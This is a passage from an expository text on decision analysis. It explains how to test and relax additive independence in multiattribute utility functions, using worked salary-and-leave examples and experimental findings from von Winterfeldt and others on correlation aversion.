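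The sum is sensitive to small errors. If both of the employee's probabilities were 0.1 too high, the true constants would be 0.6 and 0.4 and the function would be additive. If both were only 0.05 too high, the sum would still be 1.1 and k would be about −0.34. An analyst who gets a sum near 1 should therefore repeat the questions before drawing a conclusion.

The sum-of-constants check works for any number of attributes, but only if the utility function is already known to be additive or multiplicative. The employee's function in the previous example was neither, even though its constants, ½ and ½, sum to 1.

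When this check applies, it takes almost no extra work. Keeney points out that the additive and multiplicative forms require the same information, one utility function and one scaling constant for each attribute. The analyst can therefore assess these before choosing a form, then use the additive form if the constants sum to 1 and the multiplicative form if they don't. The check fails if the analyst asks for importance weights and rescales them to sum to 1, as people often do, because the rescaling removes the evidence of interaction.

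### Trade-offs in place of paired lotteries

Delquié and Luo developed a test that does not use paired lotteries. In *A simple trade-off condition for additive multiattribute utility* (1997), they show that two trade-off judgments are enough to determine whether a multiplicative utility function is in fact additive, however many attributes it has. They argue that this test can be easier and more reliable than the lottery test in textbooks.

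Trade-offs among sure outcomes can be used to test for additive independence if they are measured on the scales given by the utility functions for each attribute. Preferences among sure outcomes alone cannot show whether utility is additive, but someone who uses the multiplicative model also has to assess these utility functions, using lotteries over each attribute.

The employee with constants of 0.7 and 0.5 can illustrate the principle. Suppose that leave falls from 30 days to 10, and the analyst asks how much extra salary would make up for it. In the additive form, the required rise in u₁, the utility of salary, is k₂/k₁ at every starting salary. In the multiplicative form it is

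(k₂/k₁)(1 + kk₁u₁),

where u₁ is the utility of the starting salary. This depends on the starting salary unless k = 0, so the analyst can compare the answers at two starting salaries.

If this employee's utility rises in a straight line with salary, they need an increase of about $28,600 when they start from $60,000, but only $24,000 when they start from $76,000. The required increase is smaller at the higher starting salary, so k is negative.

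Another employee could give the same two answers and have an additive utility function, but only if their utility for salary curved upwards, making them risk-seeking about salary. The analyst can use the trade-offs to tell the two employees apart only if they have assessed the curve correctly. Suppose an employee with an additive utility function needs more dollars at the higher starting salary because they are risk averse about salary. An analyst who wrongly assumed that this employee's utility for salary was a straight line would conclude that k was positive.

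Any test of this kind also assumes that the multiplicative model holds, so the analyst must still check utility independence first. The test replaces only the matched pair of lotteries.

### A hospital blood bank

Keeney did one of the early assessments for a doctoral thesis at MIT, *Multidimensional utility functions* (1969), and published it as a worked example in *Illustrated Procedure for Assessing Multiattributed Utility Functions* (1972). The decision maker was the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. Ordering too little risked a shortage, where a doctor requests blood that the hospital does not have, while ordering too much left blood on the shelf past its legal lifetime, which was 21 days in most American hospitals at the time. The two attributes were the percentage of blood short and the percentage outdated.

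Keeney first verified that the attributes were utility independent and then applied the two-attribute theorem. This reduced the task to finding two one-attribute functions and the constants that combine them. Keeney judged that the resulting function represented the nurse's preferences reasonably well.

The nurse had a liberal arts degree and no formal scientific training but was interested in the procedure, and Keeney thought it went very smoothly. After similar experiences with other people, Keeney suspected that willingness to think hard about the consequences matters more than a quantitative education. This is encouraging for anyone who plans to ask non-specialists such questions, although it is the impression of Keeney, who ran the assessments.

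An analyst can also check the finished utility function against new choices. Keeney's survey describes how Yntema and Klem did this with twenty US Air Force pilots. They first assessed how safe each pilot thought it was to land with a given cloud ceiling, visibility and amount of remaining fuel. Each pilot then chose the better situation in each of forty pairs, and Yntema and Klem found the agreement with the utility functions satisfactory. The pairs contained no lotteries, so they tested only how the functions ranked sure outcomes. To check additivity this way, the new choices would have to include lotteries.

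### How the answers can mislead

Testing over ranges that are too narrow is one of several common mistakes that make preferences look more additive than they are. For the employee with k of −0.57, the two lotteries differ by 0.1 in expected utility over the full ranges. If the levels in the test cover only a quarter of each attribute's utility range, the difference is one sixteenth as large, about 0.006. The employee may not notice a difference that small, and an analyst who then applies the additive function to the full ranges will make errors sixteen times as large.

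Another mistake is to accept indifference too quickly. People may say two lotteries are equally good because they find the comparison difficult or want to move on. The analyst can add $1,000 to both salaries in one of the lotteries and ask again. A person who was truly indifferent should now prefer the improved lottery. If they still have no preference, their first answer was too imprecise to support additivity.

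People may also judge each attribute's gamble separately. In von Winterfeldt's gambles on gasoline and ground beef, a subject could notice that both gambles give an even chance of gasoline and an even chance of beef, and conclude that they are equally good. A subject who reasons this way is assuming additive independence, so the answer doesn't test it. To discourage this, the analyst can describe complete outcomes ("heads, you get this job; tails, you get that one") instead of listing the chances for each attribute.

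Other mistakes make attributes appear to interact when they do not. An employee may assume that a job with high pay and little leave must be exhausting, or that one with low pay and long leave has no future. Either assumption makes the mixed lottery less attractive, so salary and leave look like complements. The analyst should make clear that the jobs are otherwise identical.

Distorted probabilities are harder to detect, because they can affect the test and the cross-check in the same way. Suppose an employee has an additive utility function with constants of 0.6 for salary and 0.4 for leave, but distorts probabilities. The employee gives a 0.7 chance of the better outcome a weight of 0.6, and an even chance a weight of 0.4. In the worked assessment, this employee would also answer 0.7 and 0.5, so the constants would seem to sum to 1.2. The employee would value the mixed lottery at 0.4 ×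 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48 and the all-or-nothing lottery at 0.4, and so would prefer the mixed one, as the analyst predicted. Both results would suggest that salary and leave are substitutes, although they do not interact in this employee's preferences.

Lotteries over salary alone can expose the distortion, because interactions between attributes can't affect the answers. The analyst first finds the salary A that is as good as a 50–50 lottery between the worst and best salaries. The analyst then finds B, which is as good as a 50–50 lottery between A and the best salary, and C, which is as good as a 50–50 lottery between A and the worst. For someone who maximises expected utility, A, B and C have utilities of ½, ¾ and ¼, so a 50–50 lottery between B and C must be as good as A. The employee who gives even chances a weight of 0.4 will prefer A.

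## What happens when the condition fails

People who violate additive independence in experiments usually prefer the mixed lottery to the all-or-nothing one. Von Winterfeldt documented this most fully, using gambles on gasoline and ground beef. The 18 subjects were students and staff at the University of Southern California who could all use both goods. Each received $12 and knew that some of the gambles would be played for real.

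In each of two sessions, the subjects compared the same 45 pairs of options. For each pair they marked a preference, rated its strength from 0 to 100, and named the amount of cash they considered as good as each gamble. In the nine pairs that tested additive independence, one gamble yielded 16 gallons of gasoline on heads and none on tails, the other did the reverse, and both yielded the same amounts of beef on heads and on tails.

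When the amount of beef was constant at 0 or 5 pounds, every response was indifference, and at 10 pounds 94% were. This shows only that subjects did not care which side of the coin brought the gasoline. When the beef varied too, one gamble paired the larger amount of beef with no gasoline and the other paired it with the 16 gallons:

| Amounts of beef | Preferred mixed gamble | Indifferent | Preferred all-or-nothing gamble | Mean difference in cash value |
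|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 5 pounds | 83% | 14% | 3% | $0.75 |
| 5 or 10 pounds | 59% | 22% | 19% | $0.90 |
| 0 or 10 pounds | 81% | 8% | 11% | $1.23 |

Each row covers 36 responses, two from each subject. Reversing the order of the beef amounts gave similar results, with 72%, 53% and 78% preferring the mixed gamble.

Subjects said they preferred to win something either way. They did not change their minds when von Winterfeldt pointed out that both gambles gave the same chance of winning each good. Instructions made no systematic difference either. In the second session, six subjects had to compare the gambles one good at a time before choosing, which should have made the equal chances obvious, but their preferences did not shift towards indifference.

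One subject was indifferent in all 90 comparisons. He had noticed how the pairs were constructed and thought the stakes too small to matter. When von Winterfeldt multiplied all the amounts by ten, he too preferred the mixed gambles.

The preference does not seem to come from an interaction between gasoline and beef. Von Winterfeldt measured this interaction from the cash values subjects gave to sure bundles of the two goods, and its correlation with the preference for mixed gambles was −0.03. Distorted probabilities are also unlikely to be the whole explanation. Someone who gives too little weight to an even chance of the better outcome should tend to undervalue gambles on one good as well, but only eight subjects were clearly risk averse about gasoline and six about beef.

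### A bias that no model explains

The experiment also produced a result that violated every model von Winterfeldt tested. Subjects had first stated how many gallons for certain would be as good as an even chance of 16 gallons or none. They later chose between that certain amount and the gamble, with no beef in either. Their earlier answers implied that they would be indifferent, but they preferred the certain amount in 80% of responses. Across all amounts of beef, the figure was 67%.

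Von Winterfeldt considered whether subjects had started from the average of 8 gallons and adjusted too little for their dislike of risk. That would make the stated amount too high, and so attractive later. Subjects who liked risk should then have shown the opposite bias, but the bias was general. Alternatively, people may settle a close choice by the feature they care about most, here certainty.

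The bias does not undermine the results in the table, because subjects did not have to set any amounts in those pairs. It is more of a problem for tests of utility independence, which rely on certainty equivalents. In this experiment, the preference for the certain side seemed to grow as the constant amount of the other good rose, but von Winterfeldt could not conclusively reject utility independence.

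### Earlier and later experiments

Von Winterfeldt found only four earlier experiments relevant to the question. In the first, Tversky (1967) asked subjects for selling prices for cigarettes and candy. An additive model fitted the prices of sure bundles, but the utilities inferred from gambles matched those inferred from sure bundles only if the subjective probabilities did not sum to 1. Von Winterfeldt suggests that Tversky's subjects may have violated additivity under risk, not expected utility. The second experiment was von Winterfeldt's own 1971 apartment study.

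The third was in Fischer's *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities* (1972). Fischer's formal test of additivity used job offers, although von Winterfeldt describes the outcomes as used cars. Ten students assessed the utility of 27 jobs that differed in salary, city and type of work. City and type of work interacted significantly, but the additive part accounted for 98.8% of the variation due to the attributes. In the fourth, Delbeke and Fauville (1974) compared matched pairs directly, with outcomes such as holidays and jobs. They found some violations even where preferences among sure outcomes were additive, but they had few subjects.

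Later experiments show that the direction of the preference depends on the outcomes. Payne, Laughhunn and Crum gave 128 experienced managers a single pair of two-attribute lotteries, once as gains and once as losses (described in Schneider and Lopes, 1985, *Reflection in Preferences for Multioutcome Lotteries*). For gains, 62% of the preferences were risk averse, and for losses 59% were risk seeking. A third of the managers switched from risk averse for gains to risk seeking for losses.

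Fischer, Kamlet and colleagues point out in *Risk Preferences for Gains and Losses in Multiple Objective Decision Making* that this pattern fits neither the additive nor the multiplicative model. In the multiplicative model, the sign of k determines which lottery of a matched pair is better. If more of each attribute is always preferred, the same type of lottery must be better in every pair, whether the pair involves gains or losses.

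"Correlation aversion" is now the usual term among economists for a preference for the mixed lottery. Attema, l'Haridon and van de Kuilen (2019) tested for it in *Measuring Multivariate Risk Preferences in the Health Domain*, using hypothetical changes in wealth and length of life. In their design for losses, the mixed lottery takes away either some money or some years of life, while the other lottery takes away both or neither. Subjects were correlation averse for gains but correlation seeking for losses. The method compares lotteries directly, so it does not assume that subjects maximise expected utility.

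The usual result for length of life and chronic illness is the opposite, even without any losses. Attema and colleagues report that people typically prefer a gamble between a long life without pain and a short life with pain to a gamble between a long life with pain and a short life without it. The patient whose utility was quality multiplied by years had the same preference.

Rohde and Yu (2022), in *Intertemporal Correlation Aversion*, studied payments at different times and found correlation aversion on average, though the effect could be very small. *Recursive Preferences, Correlation Aversion, and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (2023) cites a mean of 0.008 from their experiment, which means that subjects valued a lottery whose payments were both high or both low 0.8% less than one whose payments varied independently. The independent lottery is only halfway between the first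 lottery and one that always pairs a high payment with a low one, but even double that figure would be far below the violations of about 15% of cash value that von Winterfeldt reported.

Even a small effect over time matters to economists. If lifetime utility is a sum of the same function of income at each date, the curvature of that function determines how much a person dislikes both risk and unevenness in income over time. *Multiattribute Utility Theory, Intertemporal Utility, and Correlation Aversion* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2018) argues that convenient assumptions about utility over time have had counterintuitive implications for how these two attitudes are related.

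### Why additive models still predict well

The usual defence of additive models is that they predict most preferences well even when people violate the condition. Von Winterfeldt's own data support this. A model that added the expected cash values of the gasoline and the beef had a median correlation of 0.70 with the values subjects gave to the gambles. The median correlation between subjects' own answers in the two sessions was only 0.79.

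Von Winterfeldt takes the explanation from Dawes and Corrigan (1974), who identified two conditions under which additive models approximate non-additive preferences well. First, people must prefer more of each attribute whatever the levels of the others. An improvement in any attribute then raises both the true utility and the additive score, so the two tend to move together. Second, people's judgments must contain random error, which obscures much of the remaining difference.

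Von Winterfeldt and Fischer also argue that a rigorous test of the model would require people to rank complex alternatives consistently, but people ask for a decision analysis because they can't do this.

Fischer tested the defence by simulation, using 1,000 random outcomes with three, six or nine attributes. When the true utility contained products of pairs of attributes, its correlation with an additive approximation was 0.964 with three attributes and 0.990 with nine. But when it contained the product of all the attributes, the correlation was 0.678 with six and 0.48 with nine. In both cases more of each attribute was always better, so this property alone does not guarantee a good approximation.

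A high correlation can also hide an interaction that matters. The employee in the worked assessment had scaling constants of 0.7 for salary and 0.5 for leave. Suppose nine jobs pair each of three salaries, with utilities of 0, ½ and 1, with each of three lengths of leave that have the same utilities. The best-fitting additive function accounts for 98.7% of the variance in the employee's utilities for these jobs, almost the same as Fischer's 98.8%. Yet the employee prefers the mixed lottery, which has an expected utility of 0.6, to the all-or-nothing one, which has an expected utility of 0.5.

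### A reversed choice

The same employee now has two offers. Offer A guarantees $100,000 and 10 days of leave. Offer B pays $100,000 with probability 0.6 and $60,000 otherwise. Independently, it gives 30 days of leave with probability 0.6 and 10 days otherwise. The expected one-attribute utilities for salary and leave are therefore 1 and 0 for A, and 0.6 each for B.

Because salary and leave are statistically independent in offer B, the expected value of the product u₁u₂ is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The true expected utilities are

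- A: 0.7 × 1 = 0.70
- B: 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.648.

The employee should take A. An analyst who assumed additivity would rescale the constants to sum to 1, which gives weights of 0.583 and 0.417. The results would then be

- A: 0.583 × 1 = 0.583
- B: 0.583 × 0.6 + 0.417 × 0.6 = 0.60.

The analyst would recommend B. If the employee's utility increases linearly with salary, B is only as good as a guaranteed $97,000 salary with 10 days of leave, so choosing B costs the employee the equivalent of about $3,000 in salary.

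Rescaling is not the cause of the error. With the original constants and no product term, A would score 0.70 and B 0.72. The best-fitting additive function for the nine jobs, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, would give the two offers equal scores.

The additive model also gives B the same value however its salary and leave are related. If the higher salary always came with the longer leave, B's true expected utility would be 0.60. If the two came together as rarely as these chances allow, it would be 0.68. An analyst who uses the additive model therefore has no reason to ask the firm how salary and leave are related.

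Errors like this happen only when the choice is fairly close and the options have different strengths. If one offer had a better chance of a high salary and also a better chance of long leave, with salary and leave still independent, both models would favour it.

### Error or preference?

Before replacing the additive model, an analyst has to decide whether a violation of additive independence is a mistake. Von Winterfeldt distinguishes biases from violations that are purposeful and consistent. The bias towards matched amounts leads subjects to contradict an earlier answer, so at least one of the two answers needs revising. When shown the inconsistency, some subjects said they would change the amount they had set.

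A preference for mixed gambles is consistent with the subject's other answers and with expected utility theory. Fischer argues that if someone's preferences really are non-additive, a procedure meant to help them decide should be able to reflect this. That seems right, because a recommendation that went against such a preference would not follow from what the person wants.

The change of sign between gains and losses is harder to judge. Attema and colleagues kept the starting levels of wealth and longevity fixed, so their gains and losses led to different final outcomes. A person can consistently be correlation averse about good outcomes and correlation seeking about bad ones, but it would be inconsistent to reverse a preference when only the description changed. The analyst can check for such reversals by describing the same final outcomes once as gains and once as losses.

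If the preference comes from distorted probabilities and the person wants to maximise expected utility, the analyst should correct the probability weights and may be able to keep the additive function.

### What to use instead

Alternatives to the additive form differ in how many judgments they require. If jobs can have five salaries, four lengths of leave and three commutes, there are 60 combinations. After setting the utility of the worst job to 0 and the best to 1, an analyst who assumes nothing about the preferences must assess the other 58 individually. An additive function requires only six numbers for the intermediate levels of the attributes and two scaling constants, since the third constant follows from the other two.

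The multiplicative form is the replacement that requires the fewest assessed numbers. It needs nine, because the analyst must assess the third constant instead of deriving it. But the analyst must also check the utility independence conditions, and the form cannot represent the preferences of someone who is correlation averse about gains and correlation seeking about losses.

If only salary and leave interact, the analyst can group them and treat each combination as a level of a single attribute. Utility is then a function of salary and leave together plus a function of the commute. To test this, the analyst swaps the commutes of two jobs in a 50–50 lottery, keeping each salary with its leave. The grouped form needs 20 numbers, or nine if the multiplicative form holds within the group.

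Redefining the attributes may need no extra judgments. In Fischer's example, left shoes and right shoes do not contribute additively to the value of a wardrobe, but pairs of shoes may. Redefinition works when the analyst can identify what makes the attributes interact. It would not have helped with gasoline and beef, because the subjects wanted to avoid a bad result on both.

For preferences like theirs, Fischer proposes assessing an additive value function V for sure outcomes and then a curve R that converts value into utility, so that u = R(V). If R flattens as value rises, the person prefers mixed lotteries, and if it steepens, they prefer all-or-nothing ones. Fischer estimated each subject's curve from three lottery judgments, connecting the points with straight lines. The model's predictions missed the subjects' direct assessments by a median of 9 points on a 100-point scale. The additive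 utility model did equally well, and the subjects' repeated answers differed by 9 points on average, so a better model would have been hard to detect.

*An Empirical Examination of Multiple Objective Risk Attitudes* also finds that value and utility differ. Of five families of curves tested for converting one into the other, an S-shaped (sigmoid) curve worked best. A person with such a curve would prefer all-or-nothing lotteries among poor outcomes and mixed ones among good outcomes. This pattern resembles the managers' switch between losses and gains, which the multiplicative form cannot reproduce.

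### Conditional additive independence

Sometimes two attributes, such as salary and commute, each interact with a third, such as leave, but not with each other. An employee with long leave may value a high salary more because there is time to spend it, and may mind a long commute less because there are fewer days of travel.

Bacchus and Grove call this conditional additive independence. With leave fixed at any level, the employee must be indifferent between lotteries over salary and commute that have the same marginal distributions. If we write X for salary, Y for commute and Z for leave, utility has the form

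u(X, Y, Z) = f(X, Z) + g(Z, Y).

The proof applies the two-attribute argument separately at each length of leave. With reference levels x₀ and y₀, it gives

u(x, y, z) = u(x, y₀, z) + [u(x₀, y, z) − u(x₀, y₀, z)].

The first term depends only on salary and leave, and the bracketed part depends only on leave and commute. In the example, this form requires 26 numbers instead of 58. The analyst tests it by holding leave fixed, offering matched pairs over salary and commute, and repeating the questions at each length of leave.

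Bacchus and Grove represent such preferences as a graph with a point for each attribute and a line between any two that may interact. For this employee, lines join salary to leave and leave to commute, but not salary to commute. Utility is a sum of functions, one for each fully joined group of attributes that is not part of a larger one. The number of values this saves grows quickly with the number of attributes. Ten attributes with three levels each have 59,049 combinations, but if the graph is a single chain, nine tables of nine entries are enough.

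The graph does not help if every pair of attributes interacts, because all of them then form one group. Utility may still have a simpler form, such as

u(X, Y, Z) = f(X, Y) + g(Y, Z) + h(X, Z),

which has no separate three-way interaction. This is a case of generalized additive independence. It requires indifference between any two lotteries that give the same joint distribution for each group of attributes in the sum, and the groups may overlap. Here the groups are the three pairs.

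The condition is hard to test directly because the employee must weigh eight different jobs, one for each combination of good and bad levels of the three attributes. One lottery gives equal chances of the four jobs that are good on exactly one attribute or on all three. The other gives equal chances of the four that are good on none or on exactly two. Every pair of attributes has the same joint distribution in both lotteries, so the employee should be indifferent between them if the condition holds.
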